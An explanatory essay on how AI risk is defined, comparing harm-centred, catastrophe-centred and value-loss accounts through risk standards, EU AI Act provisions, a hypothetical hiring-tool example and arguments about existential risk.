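# How AI risk is understood as harm to people, as catastrophe and as loss of value

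## What does "risk" mean, and what are the three accounts of AI risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility of damage or loss from the development and use of AI systems. Companies, standards bodies, regulators and academic researchers try to assess and reduce it, mostly with methods that engineers, insurers and banks developed long before modern AI. They disagree about what the damage or loss is. Some mean harm to people, such as from a wrong diagnosis or a recruitment tool that turns women away. Others mean disasters, up to and including human extinction. A company's risk manager may mean anything that could keep the company from reaching its goals. Part of this disagreement arises because "risk" had several definitions before anyone applied the word to AI.

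People use the word "risk" loosely, and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates four meanings. A risk can be an unwanted event that may happen, or the cause of such an event, such as poor testing. It can also be the probability of the event (a 5% risk that a chatbot answers wrongly), or that probability multiplied by how bad the event would be. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, distinguish harm, which is damage, from risk, which concerns something that has not happened yet but might. They cite an Amazon recruitment tool that favoured male candidates. The bias was a risk to every woman who might apply, and it became a harm when one of them was assessed unfairly because of it.

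### Four definitions

Product engineers usually work from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which two international standards organisations publish for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of ...". The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Residual risk is what remains after protective measures. Safety requires that this risk be tolerable by the current values of society, not that it be zero. Guide 51's definition of harm does not include interference with a right, such as a discriminatory refusal of a loan.

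Hazard and risk are easily confused. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with an ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. The risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply the same distinction to AI models. They treat a measurement of what a model can do as at best a proxy for the hazard. It is little help in estimating real-world damage without information about who might use the model, against what target and by what route.

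Managers more often meet the definition in ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the guideline known as ISO 31000, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation, good or bad, from what the organisation expected. A firm therefore faces risk if it may sell twice as many licences as it planned, just as it does if it may sell half as many. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, instead calls an event with a possible negative impact a risk and one with a possible positive impact an opportunity.

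Aven (2010), a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, raises a more basic objection to the same wording in an earlier ISO text, asking whether there is no risk if nobody has defined any objectives. A pedestrian in the path of a self-driving car is at risk without having stated any objectives. ISO's note that objectives can have different aspects and apply at different levels weakens this objection but doesn't quite answer it. The wording may change, since a third edition of ISO's *Risk management* is in committee draft.

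Aven and Renn (2009), in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, define risk in terms of what humans value, whereas ISO defines it in terms of objectives. They started from two definitions common in the social sciences. The first defines risk as a situation in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain, and the second defines it as the uncertain consequence itself. They found that neither definition lets people call a risk high or low, or compare two options. They therefore redefined risk as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity for something that humans value.

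A definition of risk has to include severity. Aven points out that the number of road deaths in a country varies little from year to year, so a definition based on uncertainty alone would make traffic a small risk even though thousands die. The definition uses "uncertainty" rather than "probability" because a probability alone doesn't show how little people understand the danger. Aven imagines an analyst in the 1970s who puts the chance that an offshore diver will suffer health problems over the next 30 years at 1%. The evidence at the time gave no strong sign of danger, yet many divers later became severely ill.

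Kaplan and Garrick define risk by the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and the risk is the whole list of triplets. Risk depends on what the observer knows. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who saw no danger in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake there.

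Any such list is incomplete, as critics said of a well-known study of nuclear reactor safety. Kaplan and Garrick agree but reply that the same is true of whatever anyone might do instead of building reactors. They suggest adding an "other" category, with a probability for everything the analysts have not thought of. Analysts then at least have to state how much they think they have missed, though they will have little evidence for that number when a technology is new.

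### Expected loss

Engineers often reduce the list to a single number, the expected loss. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page, gives the basic step, which is to multiply the probability of an undesired event by its consequences. Adding up over all scenarios gives

E(loss) = p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ

where p is usually a probability per year and x is often a sum of money, so that the answer comes out in euros per year.

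In this hypothetical example, a hospital buys an AI system to read X-ray images, and its staff list three things that could go wrong in a year. For simplicity, we assume that at most one of them happens in any year. The figures are invented.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Loss if it happens | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed finding delays one patient's treatment | 0.5 | €20,000 | €10,000 |
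| Patient records leak | 0.04 | €500,000 | €20,000 |
| A faulty update misreads thousands of images before anyone notices | 0.001 | €50,000,000 | €50,000 |

The expected loss is €80,000 a year, but no actual year costs that amount. Nothing happens in almost half of all years, and most of the expected loss comes from an event that the hospital expects once in a thousand years.

Kaplan and Garrick object to calling such a number "the risk", because that treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal. They prefer a curve that gives, for every size of loss, the probability of losing at least that much. For the hospital, the probability is 54.1% for a loss of at least €20,000, 4.1% for at least €500,000 and 0.1% for at least €50 million. Aven makes the same objection using nuclear accidents and terrorism, where the expected number of deaths can be 0.01 even though there is a small chance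 of millions.

Averages also mislead on a much smaller scale. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) look at AI hiring tools. They use a legal rule of thumb that treats an outcome as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. In their illustration, two cases have the same average ratio of 0.85, which looks acceptable, but the case with the wider spread of results is over 60% more likely to fall below 0.8. If the average is 0.75, which is already below the threshold, a wider spread makes an unfair result less likely.

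### Four choices that the definitions leave open

The hospital still has to decide whose losses belong in the table. Suppose insurance caps the hospital's own bill at €1 million a year. The faulty update then contributes €1,000 instead of €50,000 to the hospital's expected loss, which drops from €80,000 to €31,000, although the patients are as badly off as before. ISO's definition suggests counting losses to the organisation that sets the objectives. Aven and Renn refer to what "humans" value, without specifying which humans or whether they include people not yet born.

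The hospital must also decide what counts as a loss. If the system misses tumours more often in one ethnic group than in another, everyone would count the delayed treatment as a loss, but they may disagree about whether the unequal treatment is a further one. Guide 51 is the most specific of the four texts, but even it lets a standard cover harm to people's health alone, to health and property, or to health, property and the environment. Under ISO 31000, a setback to any objective the organisation has adopted can count as a loss.

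Risk also depends on the period considered. An event with a probability of 0.1% in one year has a probability of about 3% over thirty years. Longer periods also include losses that no annual table would show, such as radiologists gradually forgetting how to read images without the machine. Guide 51 covers the whole life of a product, from design to disposal, but sets no horizon in years. Paté-Cornell (2025) gives the simplest quantitative definition of risk as the probability that a system fails "in a given time frame", which the analyst still has to specify.

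Adding up is the hardest of the four because the formula for expected loss is less neutral than it looks. It treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €50 million as equal to the certain loss of €50,000. The hospital could instead set a limit, for example that no loss above €10 million may have an annual probability over one in 10,000. The system would then break that limit, however small its expected loss. Or the hospital could record deaths, money and violations of rights separately, as Kaplan and Garrick allow when they treat damage as a quantity with several dimensions. Somebody would then have to decide how much of one outweighs how much of another. Guide 51 refers only to a "combination" of probability and severity and prescribes no formula.

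### From two approaches to three accounts

*Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, a blog post by Leone de Castris, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, sorts AI frameworks into "organisational" and "product safety" approaches, which differ mainly in whose loss counts. Organisational approaches assess whether an AI system will work as the body that uses or sells it expects. Leone de Castris includes in this group ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within organisations, and the AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. The NIST framework fits slightly awkwardly, because its definition of risk combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences and does not mention objectives. Product safety approaches assess what harm a product can do to individuals and society, and he includes Guide 51 and the European Union's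 AI Act among them. He reads Guide 51 as covering interference with fundamental rights, which its definition of harm does not mention.

The division is useful, and Leone de Castris is right that a single event often falls on both sides of it. A company that processes personal data unlawfully faces fines and a damaged reputation, and it also violates people's right to privacy. He aims to combine the two approaches in one taxonomy, but the taxonomy has no place for catastrophe. He gives highly advanced systems one sentence, where he writes that they can pose a "systemic risk" and gives disinformation at scale and threats to public security as examples. He does not mention extinction. The organisational approach also leaves out things that a society values but no organisation owns, such as public trust or citizens' ability to govern themselves. A comparison that includes these concerns needs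 three accounts of AI risk, which differ in how they settle the four choices.

On the harm-centred account, AI risk is possible injury to people, including to their health, safety and rights. It counts losses to anyone a system affects, such as patients, job applicants, workers and passers-by, whether or not they chose to use it. It usually considers harm that occurs while the system is in use. Similar harm has often happened before, which makes evidence easier to find. People who hold this view tend to resist combining harms and benefits into a single total, because a benefit to many users does not cancel a wrong to one person. Much of the vocabulary comes from Guide 51, and the AI Act is the best-known law that takes this approach.

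On the catastrophe-centred account, the AI risks that matter most are rare or unprecedented events of extreme scale. The loss falls on a whole society or on humanity, sometimes including all future generations, and losses below some very high level are ignored or get much less attention. The extreme case is existential risk, which Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, describes as the potential for human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. She notes that writers usually separate existential from social risks by their scope and by whether recovery is possible. When a loss is irreversible, the period to consider has no natural end, and averaging over many trials makes little sense if the worst outcome would leave nobody to run another trial. Much therefore depends on the last line of the hospital's table, and on Kaplan and Garrick's line for "other".

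On the value-loss account, AI risk is the possible loss of anything that an organisation or a society values or pursues. This may include a company's revenue, reputation, licence to operate or research lead, or a society's trust, culture or self-government. The account is the broadest and least definite of the three, because nobody can apply it without first saying whose values count. It fits the wording of both ISO 31000 and Aven and Renn, which also allows for gains. Under ISO 31000 an effect can be positive, and Aven includes gains as well as losses among the ways to express severity. A manager who follows ISO can treat the profit from a new AI product as upside risk, weigh it against possible losses, and count a decision not to adopt AI as risky too.

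The three names are labels for sorting and comparing material. Authors seldom apply them to their own work, and most frameworks mix the accounts. Touzet and colleagues, for example, write about "potentially catastrophic risks" from advanced AI, but they take their definition of risk from Guide 51, a text for ordinary products. They set aside ISO 31000 as a tool for organisations because, they argue, the risks of advanced AI reach beyond the developer to society. Kasirzadeh's paper is about the end of civilisation, but the first definition of risk it quotes is ISO's.

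## What counts as risk when the concern is harm to people?

The harm-centred account comes from product-safety law, which supplied its vocabulary of hazards, harm and residual risk, and from research on algorithmic injustice, which extended the list of harms well beyond physical injury. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines the two. It regulates a program that sorts job applications in much the same way as older laws regulate lifts and toys, and it requires the maker to protect people's fundamental rights as well as their health and safety.

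### Product safety and algorithmic injustice

European product laws set out what a machine or a toy must achieve, and since 1985 they have mostly left the technical detail to standards bodies. The manufacturer looks for hazards, reduces the risks and declares that the product conforms to the law. For some products an outside body checks this first. The method suits physical dangers because it is clear that there was a harm and who suffered it, as when a saw cuts someone's hand.

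Research on algorithmic injustice began with cases where the harm was harder to see. *Machine Bias* (Angwin et al., 2016), a ProPublica investigation, examined software that courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, the software had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Its maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Mathematicians soon proved that a predictor generally cannot satisfy both measures of fairness when reoffending rates differ between the groups, so whether the software treated Black defendants unfairly depends partly on the measure used.

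In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, a gap that an average accuracy figure would have hidden.

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 articles and frameworks from this research. "Sociotechnical" means that the harm arises from a system and its social setting together, so a program with no technical fault can still cause it. The paper identifies five types of harm, shown here with an example of each.

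| Type of harm | What people lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Social standing, through stereotypes, insults or omission | An image search for "nurse" returns almost only women |
| Allocative | A job, a loan or another opportunity | A recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men |
| Quality of service | A product that works as well for them as for others | A voice assistant keeps misunderstanding people with a regional accent |
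| Interpersonal | Privacy, safety or control in their dealings with others | A man uses a tracking app to follow his former partner |
| Social system | Conditions that a community shares, such as reliable information | Automated messages give voters the wrong polling date |

Guide 51's definition of harm covers only a small part of this table, mainly injuries to health in the fourth row and environmental damage in the fifth. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy helps a reviewer know what to look for, but it doesn't rank the harms or set a threshold for how bad a stereotype has to be before anyone should act on it.

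### Deciding that a harm has occurred

Several organisations collect cases of harm from AI, and they differ in how much proof they require. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, accepts alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system played some part. Most of its entries are based on news reports.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a narrower definition in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). An event counts as an AI incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to a harm on the OECD's list, which includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of human rights. If an event could plausibly lead to such a harm but has not, the OECD calls it an AI hazard, though Guide 51 uses the word "hazard" differently.

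CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has the most explicit test for AI harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements: an entity that suffers harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. It records tangible harms, such as an injury, separately from intangible ones, such as a loss of privacy.

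How Amazon's recruitment tool is classified depends on which definition is used. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had abandoned the tool after discovering that it was biased against women, and Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. The AI Incident Database lists the case because it accepts allegations of harm. If Amazon's account is true, the tool was only a hazard under the OECD's definition, and no woman suffered the harm that CSET's test requires.

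None of these collections can supply the probabilities that a risk assessment needs. They depend heavily on what journalists report, and they don't record how often people used similar systems without incident. Ten reports about hiring tools might come from a hundred uses or from a hundred million.

### The AI Act's steps, applied to a hiring tool

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applications, and a city council and a chain of shops buy it. The Act calls the firm the provider and the two buyers deployers. The figures in this example are invented.

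The provider first has to work out whether its tool is "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under certain EU laws. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, such as education, policing and employment. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, an article on guidance that the European Commission put out for consultation in May 2026, says that the intended purpose is the main test for the list. Ranking applicants is on the list. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the same draft guidance, human involvement has no effect on the classification, so the provider can't avoid this classification by leaving the final decision to a recruiter. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never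 those that profile people, which include tools that score applicants on their personal characteristics.

Article 3 of the Act repeats, almost word for word, Guide 51's definition of risk, which is based on the probability and severity of harm. The Act does not define "harm", but one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, lists physical, psychological, societal and economic harm, whether material or immaterial. That list covers most of the harms in Shelby and colleagues' table, but it doesn't settle hard cases. Suppose the tool marks a woman down for her sex, but a better-qualified candidate would have got the job anyway. She has lost nothing material, and the Act doesn't make clear whether she has been harmed.

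Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk-management process for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns after the sale, and take measures against them. In our example, the hazard is that the tool learned from past hiring decisions and gives low scores to people with career gaps, which are more common among women. The provider tests the tool on 10,000 old applications, half of them from women, with similar qualifications in both groups. The tool shortlists 12% of the men and 9% of the women, a ratio of 0.75. One foreseeable misuse is a busy recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications.

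After the provider retrains the tool without the information on career gaps, the rates are 11% for men and 10.2% for women, a ratio of about 0.93. Among the 5,000 women in the test, 40 fewer still get a place than would at the men's rate. Article 9 requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges this. For a hiring tool, the provider does so in practice, because the Act lets providers of such systems check their own conformity without an outside body.

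Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the duty through a principle from industrial safety, "as low as reasonably practicable". A provider would reduce risk until further reduction became grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and should not deploy the system if the remaining risk were still unacceptable. This rule is workable but fits the text loosely, because Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost. The Act also sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion into privacy, as Teichmann notes, so a provider cannot use it to determine whether 40 women are too many.

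Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Before using the tool, the council must describe how and for how long it will use it, which groups it may affect, what harm they may suffer, who will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the authorities of the result. The chain of shops has no such duty, because Article 27 covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Applicants to the council therefore have a protection that applicants to the shops lack, although the same software may treat both equally badly.

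**Reporting serious incidents.** Suppose that after a year an update makes the tool reject nearly everyone over 55. Article 3 lists four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Age discrimination falls under the last. Under Article 73, the provider must report it once it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days if someone has died. The word "serious" qualifies harm to health and property but not infringement of rights, so on a literal reading even a minor infringement is reportable.

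### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Providers of hiring tools do not have to follow the high-risk rules yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, printed as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its recitals give late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for changing the timetable. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its author updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

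- 2 December 2026 for the new bans;
- 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the eight listed areas, including employment, which is 16 months later than planned;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, a delay of 12 months.

The new bans cover AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce such material. It also may not sell a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban applies to deployers only when they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoonish images.

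The Omnibus also eases the impact assessment in Article 27. The council can now refer to, or copy from, the data-protection assessment it may already have had to make, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has to provide a questionnaire for the purpose. This saves work, but data protection is only one of the rights at stake. A council that copies too freely could describe in detail how it stores applications while saying very little about whom the tool rejects.

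### The draft standard on risk management

The Act leaves much of the detail of Article 9 to a European standard, now in draft as prEN 18228 (iTeh Standards, *AI Risk Management*). If the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. The committee drafting the standard for CEN and CENELEC, Europe's two main standards organisations, declined to write it jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context" (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2024).

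The draft supplies the definition of harm that the Act lacks. It starts from Guide 51's definition, adds interference with fundamental rights, and removes damage to property and the environment unless that damage can in turn hurt people or their rights. An interference doesn't have to cause any loss. Reading a person's private data without consent is an interference even if nothing follows from it and the person never finds out. So under the draft, the woman who would not have got the job anyway was still harmed, provided that the tool's treatment of her impaired her protection against discrimination.

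The provider has to identify hazards and the situations in which people are exposed to them, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, test the system and keep monitoring it after the sale. It must also set objective criteria for accepting each residual risk and the overall residual risk. The draft does not set an acceptable level of risk. Like Guide 51, it refers to the "current values of society", but the provider decides what these imply for its product. According to the draft, consulting affected people is useful here, and groups such as charities can speak for them.

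Our provider might decide that every group's selection rate must be at least 0.9 times the highest group's. A competitor might choose 0.8, the American rule of thumb. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) found in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European courts judge discrimination case by case and have set no general statistical threshold. Both firms could well satisfy the standard with products that differ in how they treat women. Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time, but this draft leaves the choice to companies that gain from lenient ones.

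The defence is that no single level of acceptable risk could suit hiring, border control and medical devices. ISO 14971, the established risk-management standard for medical devices, also lets the manufacturer decide what risk is acceptable. But decades of clinical evidence and many specialised standards guide that decision, and outside bodies examine the riskier devices. Hiring tools have no such evidence, standards or outside examination.

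The draft was not yet a standard in late 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. An enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May 2026. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German institute's public comment period as 11 September to 11 November, and iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. Publication on that date would leave providers of hiring tools about eight months before the rules apply.

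ETUC reports that an earlier draft from the same committee, on quality management, drew 1,288 comments at its enquiry and did not get enough votes. According to European Parliament Research in October 2026, it is the only harmonised standard for the Act published so far. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the final vote. The committee then deals with any comments only in the next version, so a provider could follow a standard with known faults that have not yet been corrected. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

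### Can a breach of a right have a probability and a severity?

Article 9 requires providers to treat discrimination like a safety defect, by estimating how likely and how severe it is and reducing it until the remaining risk is acceptable. A European court examining an interference with a right instead asks whether it has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, is necessary and proportionate, and leaves the core of the right intact. If the tool unlawfully rejects one woman, she has a claim even if it treated the other 4,999 fairly. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute, so no benefit can justify interfering with them.

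The draft standard allows for these differences. It separates absolute rights from qualified ones, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions, and it does not require severity to be a number. But its definition of harm is too broad. When a council lawfully checks a prospective care worker's criminal record, it interferes with that person's privacy, so the draft counts the check as a harm. To tell acceptable interferences from unacceptable ones, the provider has to judge proportionality as a court would, usually before it knows who will use the product and for what.

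People who work on human rights do grade violations, however. Under the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies that cannot address everything at once should begin with the most severe effects, judged by their gravity, the number of people affected and whether they can be put right. According to ETUC, a guide by the Danish Institute for Human Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law applies severity and likelihood to the assessments under Article 27. Legislators do something similar in the Omnibus recitals, where they accept that the ban on intimate images interferes with freedom of expression but defend it as proportionate. They also treat a provider's safeguards as adequate if these prevent the forbidden images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, so even an outright ban involves a judgement about probability.

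Grading is a defensible way to decide which problems to fix first and how much effort to spend on them, but a poor way to decide what is permissible. A provider who knows that its tool discriminates unlawfully against a few people can't make this lawful by calling the number acceptable. For a right, "acceptable residual risk" can reasonably mean at most that some violations may still happen despite proper precautions, and that the victims keep their full claim when they do. Similarly, car makers sell cars knowing that a few will have defects, but they remain liable for the injuries these cause.

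### Harms that are thin, impersonal or new

With the retrained hiring tool, each woman's chance of being shortlisted is 0.8 percentage points lower than a man's. No applicant would notice the difference, and hardly any could prove it. But if a million women apply through the tool, about 8,000 of them miss the shortlist because of this gap. The harm-centred account can cover this if someone measures outcomes for groups as well as individuals, and the draft standard does include harm to groups.

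Harm is harder to address when it comes from many systems together. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) consider what happens if many employers use the same algorithm. A quirk that would otherwise keep someone out of one job may then shut that person out of a whole field of work, even though each employer's use may look harmless on its own. Article 9 of the EU AI Act does not solve this problem, since it requires each provider to examine only its own system and covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

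Other harms have no identifiable victim. If automated messages make people less willing to believe genuine election notices, they damage something that citizens share, but no single citizen has an obvious complaint. Smuha (2021) calls this societal harm in *Beyond the individual*, and argues that EU law on AI relies too heavily on individuals to show that a system has wronged them. She borrows her remedies from environmental law: public monitoring, impact assessments that citizens can comment on, and rights to information and access to courts for people who have suffered no personal harm. These remedies would considerably widen the account of risk as harm to people without abandoning it, because shared goods would still be protected for their importance to people. Article 27 does only a little of this, since it requires some deployers to consider affected groups but doesn't give those groups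 a right to take part.

An approach based on past incidents is weakest at addressing harms that have never occurred. For example, the original Act of 2024 did not specifically prohibit "nudification" apps, and lawmakers introduced the new bans after many people had already suffered. The Omnibus recitals cite the widespread use of such systems since 2024 as a reason for the change.

Defenders of the account can answer that the Act generally applies before anyone is harmed. It classifies systems before anyone has used them, and Article 9 covers foreseeable risks as well as known ones. Teichmann reads the bans on practices such as social scoring as precautionary, since they apply before the harm occurs. The Act also has separate rules on "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models. And testing can reveal a danger that no incident has yet shown, as it did with the career gaps.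 But the provider knew to run that test because researchers had documented discrimination in hiring for decades. With a wholly new kind of harm, it would have no way to estimate how often the harm occurs and no scenario to test.

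## What counts as risk when the concern is catastrophe?

The catastrophe-centred account deals mostly with events that have never happened. Philosophers developed its main ideas while writing about human extinction from any cause, including asteroids, nuclear war, engineered viruses and AI. AI companies and legislators later adopted parts of the account, usually setting the threshold for catastrophe far below extinction.

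### Existential risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as a threat that could wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and an existential risk is both global and terminal. A worldwide recession doesn't qualify because it is endurable, and a genocide doesn't because it is local, though terminal for its victims. Bostrom also counts a world war with conventional weapons as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, but adds that this doesn't make such a disaster acceptable.

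The second half of the definition covers lost potential, so a catastrophe need not kill anyone. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes four classes:

- human extinction, if it comes too early;
- permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", which is close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve;
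- flawed realisation, where humanity reaches that stage but wastes most of what it makes possible;
- subsequent ruination, where a good start later goes permanently wrong.

His example of flawed realisation is a future in which machines without consciousness have replaced people. That future might contain great wealth, but nobody would be there to enjoy it.

Bostrom accepts that some of these classes depend on contestable values. A peaceful society that permanently stopped developing technology at slightly above today's level would count as permanent stagnation, but many people would not call that a catastrophe. In such cases the catastrophe-centred account comes close to the value-loss account, except that it considers loss to humanity rather than to an organisation.

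Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, uses a shorter definition: existential risks "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers and a dystopia that nobody can escape, but not a new dark age, however terrible, if it would end. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone would be a poor definition. Humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so the catastrophe has to be early extinction.

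### The argument for priority

The argument for putting these risks first starts from the size of the loss. Bostrom borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the death of everyone would also end all future history.

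Bostrom puts a number on that history. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about 100 years, the number of future lives is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

or ten million billion. He also gives far larger estimates that include space travel and minds running on computers, but his argument doesn't need them. It does need several assumptions about value. Two similar lives must be worth twice as much as one, a life must count equally whenever it occurs, and the lives of people who may never exist must count as much as those of people alive now.

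The loss would also be final. Aviation regulators can investigate a crash and change the rules for later flights, but Bostrom (2002) points out that nobody can manage existential risk by trial and error. The institutions and instincts people developed through floods, epidemics and ordinary wars may therefore be poor guides. Ord likewise concludes that these risks require foresight because there would be no second chance.

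Bostrom concludes that even a small reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe is worth a great deal. Reducing it by a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 100 million lives. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This differs from choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so the worst case is extinction whatever anyone does, and people following that rule would simply enjoy themselves while they can.

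People who reject this arithmetic can still give existential risk some priority. Bostrom mentions the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics partly on loyalty to humanity's shared projects, such as science, art and the search for a more just society. Others might see a duty to pass on what earlier generations left. Even if only people alive today count, a 1% chance that all eight billion of them die is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

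### Objections and replies

The obvious weakness is that nobody knows the probabilities. Bostrom says that much of the risk lies in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method can assign precise values. He replies that a risk can be hard to quantify without being small. In his example, a cave is unsafe for someone deciding whether to enter if they can't tell whether it contains a hungry lion. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time, given what people knew.

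He adds that a very low estimate is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. To take invented figures, suppose an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does, the overall probability is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the original estimate. A tiny number from an uncertain model should therefore not reassure anyone very much. This argument doesn't help to rank dangers, though, because it applies to any disaster that people understand badly.

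Another objection is that tiny probabilities would dominate every decision. Suppose a foundation can save a million lives for certain, or fund research with a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the two options have the same expected value. If the chance were one in a billion, the research would have ten times the expected value. Nobody can measure chances like these, or even be sure that the research wouldn't make extinction slightly more likely.

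Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb and says that there are other moral ends, but he doesn't say when those should take priority. If decision-makers ignored every probability below some cut-off, they might miss many small risks that add up to a large one. The better reply to the worry about tiny probabilities is that the probability isn't tiny. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10–20% for all existential risks this century were fairly typical among people who had studied them, though these estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement. The case for acting doesn't depend on astronomical numbers if the risk from AI is anywhere near 1%, but it depends on them almost completely if the risk is nearer one in a billion.

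The lack of a record also makes it hard to learn which precautions work. Supporters can point to some indirect evidence. Bostrom notes that smaller meteor impacts help scientists estimate the probability of a large one. Humanity's long survival is also evidence, since Ord dates our species to about 200,000 years ago. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each of those 2,000 centuries, the chance of surviving them all would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 500 million, so the natural risk is probably much lower. Some philosophers question this inference because nobody would be around to make it if humanity had died out. The calculation also doesn't apply to risks from new technologies.

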